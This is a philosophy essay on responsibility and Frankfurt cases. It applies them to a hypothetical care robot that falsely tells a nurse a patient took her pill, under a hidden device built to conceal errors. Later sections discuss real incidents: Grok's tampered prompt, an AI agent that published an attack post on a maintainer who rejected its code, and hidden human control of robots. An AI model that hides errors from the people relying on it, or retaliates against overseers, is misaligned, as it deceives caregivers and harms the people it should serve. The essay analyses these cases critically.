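Guidance control requires that the mechanism that actually produced the act respond to reasons and be the agent's own. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way the act came about. Jones's ordinary reasoning is one mechanism, and Black's tampering with his brain would be another. To judge whether Jones is responsible, we hold fixed the mechanism that operated and ask how it would have responded to different reasons.

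Nobody responds to every good reason, so the theory has to say how much responsiveness is enough. Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book, also called *Responsibility and Control*, rejects "strong" responsiveness as too much to demand and "weak" responsiveness as too little, and settles on a moderate kind. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, quote the definition. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if, when the agent acts on it:

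- she would recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to someone who knows her values and beliefs; and
- in at least one possible situation where she had sufficient reason to do otherwise, she would do otherwise for that reason.

Recognising reasons is a more demanding requirement than acting on them. Coates and Swenson imagine Eric, who counts a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket but does not count $1,001 or $2,000 as one. He fails the first requirement because he does not grasp what is bad about a high price. The second requirement is easy to meet. Marcia, who is depressed, breaks a promise to collect a friend from the airport. Her depressed reasoning still meets the second requirement, because she would have left her flat for a million dollars or if it had been on fire.

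Michael McKenna thinks one such situation is not enough. Coates and Swenson take no position on the minimum number, but they add that responsibility comes in degrees and that the degree depends partly on how much the circumstances would have to change before the agent acted on a sufficient reason. They therefore think Marcia deserves less blame than Thomas, who broke the same promise because he wanted to watch a film.

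The technician could apply the test to the robot's lie by varying the missed pill, which might be a vitamin, a painkiller or a heart drug that the patient can't safely go without. A mechanism that grasps the reasons for honesty should treat danger to the patient as a reason to tell the truth, and greater danger as a stronger reason. If the robot would admit to missing a painkiller but not a heart drug, it is in Eric's position.

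The technician must disconnect the standby device before running these trials. Otherwise the robot would lie every time, and the trials would measure the device's effect. Disconnecting it is fair because the device never intervened in October. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, what might have happened matters only as evidence about the mechanism that did operate. The idle device provides no such evidence, so it doesn't affect the assessment.

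### Is the device part of the robot?

Someone might object that the device sits in the same casing as everything else, so it was part of the mechanism that ran all year. Fischer offers no formula for telling mechanisms apart and relies on our intuitions about clear cases.

A human case suggests that responsibility doesn't depend on whether the control is inside the agent. In *Alternative possibilities in context*, Kaiserman describes Ann, who decides for her own reasons to steal Cecilia's bag. If she had decided not to, her latent kleptomania would have made her steal it anyway. The kleptomania is inside Ann, but it played no part in how she came to steal the bag.

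Separating the mechanism behind a choice from a device attached to it can be harder in software than in Ann's case. Suppose the robot could speak only sentences that a filter had approved, and the filter would never approve an admission of error. The filter's approval would then be one of the causes of the lie, so it would be fair to count the filter as part of the mechanism. A robot with this filter could not admit an error whatever its reasons for doing so, and would therefore fail Fischer and Ravizza's test for this kind of choice. The standby device is different because the robot did not need its approval and would have lied in the same way without it. The technician therefore needs to know whether the robot's choices had to pass through the device or whether the device only monitored them.

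The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own is a bigger obstacle for the robot. Fischer includes it because someone could secretly implant a mechanism that responds well to reasons. The victim of mind control in *The Manchurian Candidate* can reason, but the reasoning isn't his own. On Fischer's view, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which involves having certain beliefs about their own agency and its effects in the world. A robot that says "that was my mistake" meets this condition only if it has those beliefs, and a manufacturer could easily program it to say the words without them. Another problem is whether a mechanism that somebody else designed can be the robot's own, but the standby device doesn't make that problem harder.

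### The flicker of freedom

Defenders of the principle have looked for an alternative that Black leaves open. If Jones had been about to decide differently, Black would have had to force him, so Jones could at least have avoided performing the act *on his own*. Fischer calls the alternatives that remain in such cases "flickers of freedom". Robinson (2023), in *Self-Inflicted Frankfurt-Style Cases and Flickers of Freedom*, defends the view that Jones is directly responsible for making the decision on his own, which he could have avoided. Similarly, the robot could have avoided lying on its own, though it would then have been forced to lie.

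Peter van Inwagen's version of this defence depends on the idea that events with different causes are different events. If Black's computer had made Jones vote for Reagan, that would have been a different vote from the one Jones actually cast, so Jones could have avoided casting that one. In a 1982 article, Fischer disputes this idea with the example of the attack on Pearl Harbor, which would presumably have been the same attack if the emperor had ordered it in different words.

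Fischer's main reply is that a flicker is too slight to explain why anyone is responsible. Suppose Jones would have blushed before starting to decide the other way, and Black would have stepped in as soon as he saw the blush. Then Jones's only alternative was to blush, which is involuntary, and it is hard to see how being able to blush could make him responsible for his vote. Fischer says that an alternative has to be "robust" to help the principle's defenders. Robinson accepts this, but thinks that refraining from making the decision on one's own is robust enough.

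Stockdale has tried to remove even this alternative, in a case that Robinson discusses. Gary is forgetful but has extraordinary self-control. In the morning he starts a hidden process in his brain. That evening, it will make him decide to take his wife out for their anniversary unless he makes the same decision at that moment without it. He forgets the process, remembers the anniversary and decides unaided. Stockdale argues that Gary would have made even the forced decision on his own, since he set up the process himself.

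Robinson objects that Gary's technique sounds like casting a spell, and that Stockdale misunderstands what it is to act on one's own. A robot that could edit its own standby settings avoids the first objection, so it makes a better example than Gary. But the second objection applies equally to the robot. If the settings it chose in the morning force its choice in the evening, regardless of how it weighs the reasons by then, it does not make the evening choice on its own.

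The household doesn't need to settle this dispute. If the robot was a moral agent, Fischer can hold it responsible for lying, and Robinson can hold it responsible for lying on its own. The nurse was angry because the robot chose to deceive her, and both descriptions include that choice.

### The sign that triggers the device

Black has to know what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet each argued that relying on such a sign creates a dilemma for Frankfurt, which Robinson summarises. If the sign, or whatever it indicates, causally determines the decision, incompatibilists will deny that Jones is responsible, whether or not Black is there, so the example has to assume that determinism is compatible with responsibility. If the sign is only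 a reliable guide, Jones could still decide otherwise after giving the sign Black hoped for.

Alfred Mele and David Robb responded with a case that doesn't depend on any sign of what the agent is likely to do. Black starts a process in Bob's brain that will make him decide at a certain moment to steal Ann's car, unless he decides to steal it on his own at that moment. Bob's own deliberation, which is not deterministic, leads him to decide to steal the car. Loutensock (2021), in *Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases*, objects to the dilemma itself, arguing that some of Ginet's conditions fail and that a defender of Frankfurt can escape it by expanding the example.

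Fischer suggested in 1982 that incompatibilists could accept Frankfurt's conclusion without giving up their own. They can agree that responsibility depends on what actually led to the act, but argue that determinism threatens responsibility because it actually compels people, whereas Black stands ready to compel Jones but never does.

The dilemma does not help excuse the robot either. If the robot's software is deterministic, the device can predict its choices by running a copy of the program slightly ahead. An incompatibilist will say that the robot was not responsible for the lie, but her reason is determinism, which she could have cited before anyone found the device. If the robot's choices involve real chance, a device that relies on signs of what the robot will choose could miss one, so the robot might have told the truth after all. Only a device like Mele and Robb's avoids both outcomes.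 In that case the household has to judge the robot as we would judge Bob, and it is hard to see why Bob should escape blame for the theft because of a process that played no part in his decision.

### Can a device that does nothing change what an agent is able to do?

Neil Levy attacks step 2 in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, arguing that an intervener who does nothing can still give someone an ability, so we shouldn't assume that such an intervener can't take one away. Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, quote an example. Jillian, a good swimmer who is terrified of deep water, sees a child drowning. On its own, her phobia would defeat any attempt at rescue, though she doesn't realise how strong it is. Without her knowledge, a neurosurgeon has implanted a chip that would calm her if she decided to try. She doesn't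 try, and the child drowns.

With the chip in place, Jillian could have saved the child, so she seems responsible for the death. Without it, she could not have saved the child and would not be responsible for the death, though she would still deserve blame for not trying. The chip seems to make this difference even though it did nothing. Levy thinks we ignore Black only because we wrongly assume that a person's mental capacities depend entirely on what is inside her.

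Cova replies that the chip may change what Jillian failed to do rather than what she was able to do. Without the chip she failed to try, and with it she failed to save the child. He compares her to a woman with a phobia who carries a potion that would suppress it. Until the woman drinks it, she lacks the ability to save the child, but saving the child is still possible for her.

Cova and Naar distinguish capacities that responsibility requires only in certain circumstances, such as the capacity to save a child, from capacities that it always requires, such as the capacity to respond to reasons. Jillian's chip affects her capacity to save the child, but it doesn't follow that Black can remove Jones's capacity to respond to reasons by standing nearby. Cova also argues that Frankfurt doesn't need step 2, because Jones seems responsible when we consider his case directly. Levy answers that this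 intuition may come from the same mistaken assumption about the mind.

The judgements about the purse and the lie still stand because of the distinction between capacities. But Levy's example shows that an unused device can matter when an agent is blamed for failing to bring something about. Suppose the robot never reached for the missed pill, but a second device would have locked the medicine drawer if it had. The robot might be responsible for not trying to give the patient her medicine, but it is hardly responsible for her going without it.

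Fischer credits Ginet with a similar point. A man wrongly believes he could stop the rain by praying, but he doesn't bother to pray. His inability to stop the rain played no part in his choice not to pray, so Frankfurt's method of subtraction seems to make him responsible for the rain continuing. That can't be right, so the method needs a limit for omissions.

### Vihvelin's coin

Kadri Vihvelin rejects step 4 in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, beginning with a distinction between two ways Black might work. A *conditional* intervener waits until Jones begins to choose or act against the plan, so Jones can always at least begin to do so. A *counterfactual* intervener responds to an earlier sign and prevents the unwanted choice from starting. Vihvelin thinks most philosophers were wrong to assume that a counterfactual intervener would leave Jones no alternatives.

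Vihvelin imagines betting on heads in a coin toss. Her friend Black can predict every morning how the coin will land that evening. If he foresees tails, he fixes the coin so that it lands heads. If he foresees heads, he does nothing. One evening, after Black has done nothing, the fair coin lands heads. Vihvelin says that she won that toss fairly, because the coin could have landed tails. Anyone betting on tails will always lose while Black is at work, but this shows only that the coin never will land tails, not that it can't.

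The logic is simple. On every toss, one of two things is true:

(heads, and tails was possible) or (heads, and tails was impossible)

It follows that the coin always lands heads, but not that tails was impossible on any particular toss. Vihvelin likewise argues that Jones can choose otherwise whenever Black leaves him alone, even though he never will.

In *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Cohen (2016) argues that Vihvelin's position is incompatible with similar cases in which an idle intervener gives someone an ability. Jillian's may be such a case. If Black's unused power makes no difference to what Jones can do, the neurosurgeon's unused power should make no difference to what Jillian can do. Vihvelin could reply, as Cova does, that the chip gives Jillian a possibility but not an ability. She would then have to explain why responsibility depends on abilities in Jones's case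 but on possibilities in Jillian's.

Kaiserman considers a different way to save the principle. The meaning of "could have done otherwise" depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. Jones could not have done otherwise if we hold Black's presence fixed, but he could have if we don't. Perhaps the principle uses the sense that ignores Black's presence. But the principle must still excuse a kleptomaniac, so that sense can't also ignore her compulsion. Kaiserman argues that we can separate the two cases only by asking what caused the act, which was already Frankfurt's view of responsibility.

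Vihvelin's defence doesn't give the robot an excuse, because she agrees with Frankfurt about who is responsible. Her example is John Wilkes Booth, who would be no less responsible for killing Lincoln if someone had been waiting to force him to do it. If the robot could choose at all, she can say it could have chosen to tell the truth on any day when the device did not intervene.

### The robot as a table of states

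de la Torre Dwyer, in *A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt's Agentic Counterfactual Intervention*, makes a more unusual criticism, using finite state machines. A finite state machine is a model with a limited number of states and rules for moving from each state to the next. His target is Black, but the care robot's lie is easy to model too. The table compares the standby device with an employee who has the same power to force the lie and the same instructions.

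| Current state | Next state with the device | Next state with the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to tell the nurse | Leaning towards the lie, or leaning towards the truth | Leaning towards the lie, or leaning towards the truth |
| Leaning towards the lie | Lies on its own | Lies on its own |
| Leaning towards the truth | Lies because the device forces it | Lies because the employee forces it, or tells the truth because the employee holds back |

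In October the robot considered what to do, leaned towards lying, and then lied on its own. With the device in place, the only alternative also ended in a lie, so the robot could not have told the truth. It could have done so if the employee had been there instead, because she might have disobeyed her instructions.

De la Torre Dwyer argues that Frankfurt's examples work only if Black behaves like the device, with only one possible next step in every state. The examples are meant to persuade incompatibilists who believe that an agent must have alternatives, and by their standards a Black with no alternatives isn't an agent. If Black does have alternatives, he might fail to intervene, and then Jones has an alternative too.

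One reply is that Black needn't be an agent. Frankfurt says a machine or natural forces could do his job, and the care robot's standby device was already a machine. De la Torre Dwyer maintains that various replies should not persuade this kind of incompatibilist. But even if he is right about Black, his criticism does not show that the device could choose not to intervene, as an employee might.

The table is a bigger problem for the robot than for the device. Its first row lists two possible next states for the robot. If the software is deterministic, a more detailed table that included everything the robot had seen and stored by that moment would list only one. An incompatibilist who denies that the device is an agent because it has only one possible next state must therefore deny that the robot is one too. A compatibilist can reply that something with only one next state for each set of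 inputs can still be an agent, provided that the next state changes in the right way when the reasons change. They disagree about the robot itself, so removing the device would not settle their disagreement.

### Recent work on free will in machines

The latest writing is also mostly about the robot. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) keeps alternative possibilities as a condition of free will, alongside intentional agency and causal control. In earlier work, which Kaiserman discusses, List argued that the possibilities that matter are those left open by an agent's psychological state, not by its complete physical state. A robot with deterministic circuits might then have several courses of action open to it when we describe it in terms of its aims and beliefs.

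*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises List's framework, on which a system could have free will without phenomenal consciousness, that is, even if there is nothing it is like to be that system. *No Easy Compatibilism* reviews attempts by List, Ned Markosian and Scott Sehon to reconcile free will with determinism, and judges all three unsuccessful.

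Kaiserman's objection bears most directly on a hidden device. If we hold only Ann's psychological state fixed, she could have done otherwise even when her kleptomania makes her steal, because someone might have cured her just in time. If we also hold her surroundings fixed to rule out a cure, it seems we must hold Black fixed too. Deciding what to hold fixed is even harder with a standby device inside a robot's casing, because the device isn't clearly part of either the robot's psychology or its surroundings. It is easier to ask whether the device helped cause the lie.

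### If the principle is true after all

Most defenders of the principle would still hold Jones responsible, because they think he had an alternative. Steward (2022) argues in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power* that acting means exercising a power that one could have refrained from exercising. On this view, if Jones acted, he could have done otherwise, whatever Black was planning.

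The robot is excused only if the principle is true and the device removed every alternative that matters. If both are true, the nurse must stop holding the robot to account for the lie, but she can still say that the lie was bad for her patient. She can also still call it deceitful, because attribution, as Watson describes it, does not in itself require control. Someone who agrees with Steward that an agent needs alternatives to be the source of an action would also have to withdraw the charge of deceit.

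It is less clear whether the patient can still praise the robot for returning her purse. The principle as Frankfurt states it covers praise as well as blame, so she would have to stop. If she follows Wolf instead, she can keep praising the robot as long as it was responding to the right reasons.

The excuse would also apply to very little of what the robot did that year. The manufacturer set the device to control how the robot dealt with other people's property and its own errors. The device had no effect on whether the robot was patient at mealtimes or refused to give a double dose, so the household can judge that conduct as before.

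The principle also would not excuse a robot merely because it had a stop switch or an obedience switch that nobody pressed. An unpressed switch leaves the robot's alternatives open unless somebody was ready to use it. If a relative had watched the robot every day, determined to press the obedience switch and order a lie as soon as it began to be honest, that relative would have been in Black's position, and the arguments about Jones would also apply to the robot.

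The manufacturer has no such excuse. It built a device to make sure the robot would hide its errors from the people relying on it, and as far as anyone knows, the manufacturer could have done otherwise.

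## If someone was controlling the machine, whose act was it?

Unlike a switch that nobody presses, an operator affects what the robot does. In the operator-control version of the story, an employee of the manufacturer chose to return the purse and to tell the nurse that the patient had taken her pill.

In *The Importance of Free Will*, Wolf (1981) imagined such a machine while asking whether the reactive attitudes would still be rational if determinism were true of people. Her android passes for a human being in every respect, but its programmer stays connected to it and programs its responses from day to day, or from moment to moment, so nothing it does or thinks surprises him. Wolf compares the two to an author and a character, and to a magician and a human being whose thoughts and movements the magician completely controls.

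Wolf concludes that only the objective attitude fits the facts. The android may choose what it does, but only because its programmer made it choose that, and she calls it "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer. Its decisions may follow thoughts that look like reasons, but it doesn't reason its way to them as people do, and it has no ultimate control over its values or personality. Someone who knew all this could rationally feel some emotions towards the android, but not resentment or gratitude.

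*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, argues that the android's programmer is its operator. To make it pass for human, he would need to see and hear whatever it sees and hears, and respond at once. The android is therefore a humanoid version of the remotely operated vehicles that people steer around the ocean floor and nuclear reactors, and its agency is simply his. Resenting the android is appropriate because it is the same as resenting the operator. If he commits murder through it, the police should lock him up and not the android.

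Wolf could accept most of this, since she denies that the android is responsible in its own right and the notes don't say that it is. But resentment of the android isn't necessarily resentment of the operator. The nurse had never heard of the employee when she got angry, and what she was angry about may not be true of him. If the robot's camera didn't show the untouched pill and he sincerely believed that the patient had swallowed it, then his report was false but nobody lied.

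The patient's gratitude has the same problem. She was grateful for concern as well as for the purse, and if the employee was following a company script for lost property, there may never have been any concern. She therefore can't transfer her gratitude from the robot to him without finding out why he did it. If she had thanked the wrong neighbour for clearing snow from her path, she could simply thank the right one instead.

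Unlike a remotely operated submersible, the victim of Wolf's magician has thoughts that someone else can control. If the care robot has moral status and the operator controlled its thinking as well as its limbs, none of its acts that year were its own, and he may have been wronging it the whole time.

### From choosing every act to setting an aim

Most people who control machines write instructions in advance, or set a goal and leave the rest to the machine, rather than choosing every movement. The table shows the care robot under these three degrees of control.

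| What the manufacturer decided | The purse | The lie |
|---|---|---|
| Every act, as it happened | The employee returned it. The robot contributed a steady grip. | The employee told it, if he knew about the pill. |
| A standing instruction that covered the case, such as "return lost property" or "never report a missed dose" | The manufacturer decided that the purse would go back. The remark about the patient's worry may have been the robot's. | The manufacturer decided on the deceit. The robot recognised the occasion, chose the words and went along with it. |
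| A general aim, such as "keep the patient well and the household satisfied" | The robot settled on honesty as a way to achieve the aim. | The robot settled on deceit as a way to achieve the aim. |

The table covers only attribution. To hold the robot accountable for its share, the nurse would still need to show that it was a moral agent with a fair chance to act differently.

The middle row is the hardest to judge. Following an instruction doesn't by itself make the act someone else's, since a human carer who lies because the company handbook requires it has still lied. The judgement depends on whether the robot could weigh the instruction and refuse. Suppose it would refuse an instruction to double a dose but accepts one to conceal a missed dose. Its compliance then shows that it takes deceiving the nurse less seriously than poisoning the patient. With the obedience switch on, it would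 accept both instructions, so its compliance would not show this.

### A robot with two sources of control

One machine can be under different degrees of control at the same time. Several of Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots mingled with guests at the unveiling of its robotaxi in October 2024. One guest posted that he had had "a full conversation" with the robot and that the future was here. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s Optimus bot stole the show at Tesla’s robo-taxi unveil*, judged the AI to be "all smoke and mirrors". People were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely. Fortune (2025) notes that the company did not advertise this.

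Robert Scoble, a technology promoter who attended, said an engineer had told him that AI ran the robots while they walked and that humans assisted remotely with the rest (Electrek, 2024). If this second-hand account is right, the guests should credit the operators with the conversation and the machine with the walking. The technician should likewise ask who controlled each of the care robot's actions, since it may have carried the purse by itself while somebody else supplied the kind remark.

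At least one Optimus robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. If a person was speaking through the robot, that person presumably made the admission.

### An instruction nobody was supposed to give

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of control by instruction. On 14 May 2025 it began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did this in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how often the broadcaster HBO had renamed its streaming service. Grok appeared fixated on the subject, and one user asked it why it was obsessed.

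xAI then disclosed that someone had changed Grok's prompt, the standing text that tells the chatbot how to respond, at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company called it unauthorised, and said, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, that it had got around the existing review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts and tighten its checks.

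That disclosure showed that whoever edited the prompt was responsible for Grok's obsession, but it settled less about who was responsible for the wording. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes a reply that called the genocide claim "highly debated" and then cited a group's figures on high murder rates. Nobody has shown that the editor wrote those sentences. Grok was ready to give such a lecture to someone asking about baseball, which shows at least that it was easy to steer.

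xAI used a similar explanation two months later, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the company blamed an outdated instruction in the prompt and not the underlying model. The instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones. This is a much weaker excuse than the one in May. An instruction to raise a particular topic largely explains why a chatbot raises it, but an instruction to match other people's tone leaves open whether to match a Nazi's. A human employee with the same instruction would be expected to see the difference, and if Grok's model didn't, that is a fact about the model.

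The May incident also shows why the technician shouldn't settle the matter by asking the robot. According to SpaceDaily, one user got the reply that Grok's creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. When CNBC asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to promote the idea, the reply was no. The first reply was closer to the truth, but nobody could have known that from the replies alone.

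### An aim and a personality

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent responded with a blog post attacking him for prejudice. Willison (2026), writing before anyone knew who ran the agent, took the post as a sign of how autonomous it was.

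The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh examines their account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog). The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. A separate file described the agent as a programming "God" with strong opinions, and told it not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The owner claims not to have ordered the attack or read it before it appeared.

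Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no agent, only a human pretending to be one. These are one man's estimates, and he was the post's target, but he gives reasons on both sides. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break, and it researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could. On the other hand, the owner is anonymous, has an obvious motive to play down any involvement, and could have invented the personality file.

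If the most likely account is right, no person chose Shambaugh as a target or decided to accuse him of prejudice, so those choices remain the agent's. Discovering the owner therefore changed less about whose act it was than discovering the Optimus operators did. The agent's combativeness is harder to attribute, because the agent had permission to rewrite its own personality file and the owner doesn't know when the line about not standing down first appeared. If the agent added that line, the instruction was partly its own work.

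A care robot with only a general aim would be in a similar position. It might have hidden the missed dose to keep the household satisfied, much as a salesman might falsify his figures to meet a target set by his manager. The lie would still be the salesman's own act. The Corpus Christi notes conflict with this comparison because they claim that any designed machine has only agency derived from its designer, but that argument would apply equally to a robot with no hidden controls.

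### When outsiders can't tell how much control there was

Somebody eventually owned up in the Grok and Rathbun cases, but outsiders had to work out how much control humans had on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and was meant only for AI agents. Agents there seemed to claim consciousness, start a religion based on crustaceans and declare hostility to humanity. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), investigators soon found that the site's supposed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

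Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at timing. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while an owner who prompts it will do so at odd times. Li measured this for each account:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

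Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six themes that went viral began with a clearly autonomous account. The posts that started the consciousness talk and the crustacean religion both came from accounts with irregular timing.

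The most startling claims on Moltbook probably had people behind them, but the evidence is weaker than Li's conclusions suggest. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and 82 per cent of accounts had posted too little to classify. Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent's owner had to reconnect it. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, and Li takes this to show that human-run agents came back first. But Li contradicts this when explaining a high share of regular accounts over the following days, saying that they needed no reconnecting and came back before the humans did.

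Timing also can't reveal standing instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners use configuration files to decide what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. Such an agent could repeat its owner's opinions every four hours and still count as autonomous on Li's measure. An agent whose owner typed "post something" at midnight would look human-influenced, even if the owner chose none of the post's wording.

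A more useful test is to change the instructions and see what stays the same. *Form Without Function* (2026) makes this comparison with Moltbook agents. Posting volume, comment rates and spam changed with the instructions, but the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted, so the study attributes those to the underlying models. The technician could similarly delete "never report a missed dose" from a copy of the robot and replay October. If the copy tells the truth, the lie depended on the instruction. A copy that still lies would show that the robot had a tendency to deceive, although the original may still have lied because of the instruction. Frankfurt's example of Jones, who is threatened after he has already made up his mind, raises the same difficulty.

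### What the controller answers for

A person who chooses a machine's act is as responsible for it as if he had done it himself. If the employee knew about the pill, he lied to the nurse, and being in an office miles away doesn't excuse him. If the company told him to conceal errors, it is also responsible for the lie, but its policy doesn't excuse him any more than it would excuse a human carer at the bedside.

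Whoever writes a standing instruction is responsible for what it requires and for what a careful person would have expected it to lead to, even if they are asleep when the machine carries it out. If the account given by Rathbun's owner is true, the owner never asked for an attack on anyone. But the owner gave the agent a blog and let it run with instructions not to back down. When it reported comments on its work, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". That was careless, though less bad than ordering the attack.

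Someone who has a switch but doesn't use it is in a different position, because they would be blamed for something they failed to do. Blaming them is fair only if they knew about the switch, knew or should have known what the machine was doing, and could have stopped it in time without causing something worse. Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, mention a case that seems to meet these conditions. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel, was streaming a television show, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. She hadn't steered the car into Herzberg, but her job was to be ready to take over.

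Rathbun's owner had more reason to intervene after the post appeared than before. Before then, the owner could have stopped the post only by reviewing what the agent posted. Once the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner knew there was a problem, told the agent to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after publication.

Suppose a relative who had the obedience switch with her heard the care robot lie to the nurse. She is responsible for letting the nurse be deceived, but she didn't tell the lie. She could also have corrected it without the switch, by telling the nurse about the pill. A relative who was out and had never heard of the switch is responsible for nothing. The manufacturer's responsibility falls somewhere between theirs, because it knew about the switch but wasn't monitoring the robot. A duty to monitor it would have meant listening to everything the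 patient said at home.

None of this reduces the robot's share of the blame. Two people who steal a piano together don't each get half the blame for the theft. If the robot was a moral agent, the relative's silence gives the nurse a reason to be angry with the relative too, but no reason to be less angry with the robot.

### The wrong of hiding the control

Whoever concealed the control did something blameworthy, even if nobody ever used it. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception by robots. The lie about the pill is an *external state* deception, because it misrepresents the world outside the robot. A *superficial state* deception suggests a capacity or feeling that the robot lacks, such as concern for a patient. In a *hidden state* deception, the robot's signals conceal a capacity it has. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while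 a concealed camera keeps recording.

Danaher thinks hidden state deception is the most troubling of the three, and that between a robot companion and its user it can amount to betrayal. He borrows the idea from Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as a market exchange, from thick ones, such as friendship and family. Thick relations are held together by shared history, shared meaning and a sense of belonging, and they bring duties of loyalty. Danaher argues that manufacturers who sell robots as companions or carers invite people into thick relations and can't then shirk those duties by saying the product is only a robot.

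It isn't obvious who betrays the patient. Danaher places the thick relation between the robot and its user, and treats the manufacturer as an outsider. But if the robot isn't a moral agent, it can hardly be disloyal. With operator control, the betrayer could be the employee, who spent a year in the patient's company while she confided in him without knowing he was there. With the standby device, nobody shared her life in this way. Danaher also mentions giving makers or controllers of robots the kind of professional duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client, which fits this case better. The patient would then have a complaint against the manufacturer whether or not anyone can be friends with a robot.

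On either view, how bad the concealment is depends on what the control was for. Hiding a stop switch meant to protect the patient is more odd than sinister, since the household would have been safer knowing about it. Hiding the standby device is much worse, because its purpose was to deceive, and the manufacturer was deceiving the household from the day it delivered the robot. It's no defence that the device never had to intervene.

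A manufacturer who had forgotten the switch was there would not have deceived anyone on Danaher's definition, because deception has to serve some ulterior end. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it, and that this is wrong because of the harm it does. If the family left the patient alone with the robot because they believed nobody could override it, their belief was false and dangerous even if the manufacturer had forgotten the switch. This is a good reason to make manufacturers check for such switches and disclose them, but a weaker reason to accuse a forgetful engineer of lying.

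Concealment doesn't cancel whatever kindness came with it. If the employee returned the purse because he was worried about the patient, she can be grateful for that and still be furious that he had been listening to her for a year.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

A live operator is easy to blame once someone finds him. When a machine has only a general aim and has learned for itself how to pursue it, there may seem to be nobody to blame at all. Andreas Matthias called this the *responsibility gap* in 2004. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, explains the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

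1. The machine isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible for the harm it does.
2. People are responsible only for outcomes that they could control and foresee.
3. The machine's own decisions prevent its makers and users from controlling or foreseeing the outcome.
4. So nobody is responsible, although it seems that somebody should be.

Sven Nyholm, whom Köhler is answering, tries to close the gap by treating the human and the machine as partners. Most current machines have what he calls supervised agency: they pursue goals under certain rules while someone else can stop them or take over. He compares this to an adult who robs a bank with a child and lets the child do most of the work. The adult is responsible because the two are acting together.

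Köhler agrees about the supervision but not about the partnership. A passenger in a self-driving car wants to get home and the car is heading for an address, but neither has to intend that they make the journey together. Köhler thinks the passenger is just using the car, and that people already know how to assign responsibility for using things that act for themselves, because they have long used dogs. A police dog's trainer must train it well, make it controllable and warn buyers of the risks, and its handler must keep it away from bystanders. If either fails and the dog bites a child, that person is responsible.

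Köhler can therefore grant that people sometimes can't foresee what a machine will do. He denies that this excuses them, because they chose to use it and can answer for the risk they took. If designers can't predict at all what an armed robot will do, Köhler says, it is reckless to send it out, so the unpredictability is a reason to blame them. If they have made a machine reliable but can't rule out every harm, whether they are to blame depends on how large the risk was and how careful they were. Sometimes something will go wrong even though everyone was careful enough. Köhler calls that an accident and sees no gap in responsibility.

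This seems right about the humans in the case of the lie about the pill. If the manufacturer never tested whether the robot would admit its mistakes, it was negligent. If it tested thoroughly and warned the family about what it couldn't rule out, the false report may have been nobody's fault. If a standby device was set to conceal errors, there is no gap, because the manufacturer intended that outcome. But Köhler assumes that current machines are not moral agents, so the nurse can't use his account to decide whether this robot was one. He also limits it to harmful outcomes, so it doesn't explain who, if anyone, deserves thanks for returning the purse.

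Champagne and Tonkens propose that before switching on an autonomous robot, a person should publicly agree to answer for whatever it does, including things she could neither foresee nor prevent. They call this a "blank check". They first suggested it for military robots, with a high-ranking officer or politician signing, and now extend it to all robots. They think it is fairer than looking for a scapegoat afterwards, and that it would make people think harder before switching a robot on.

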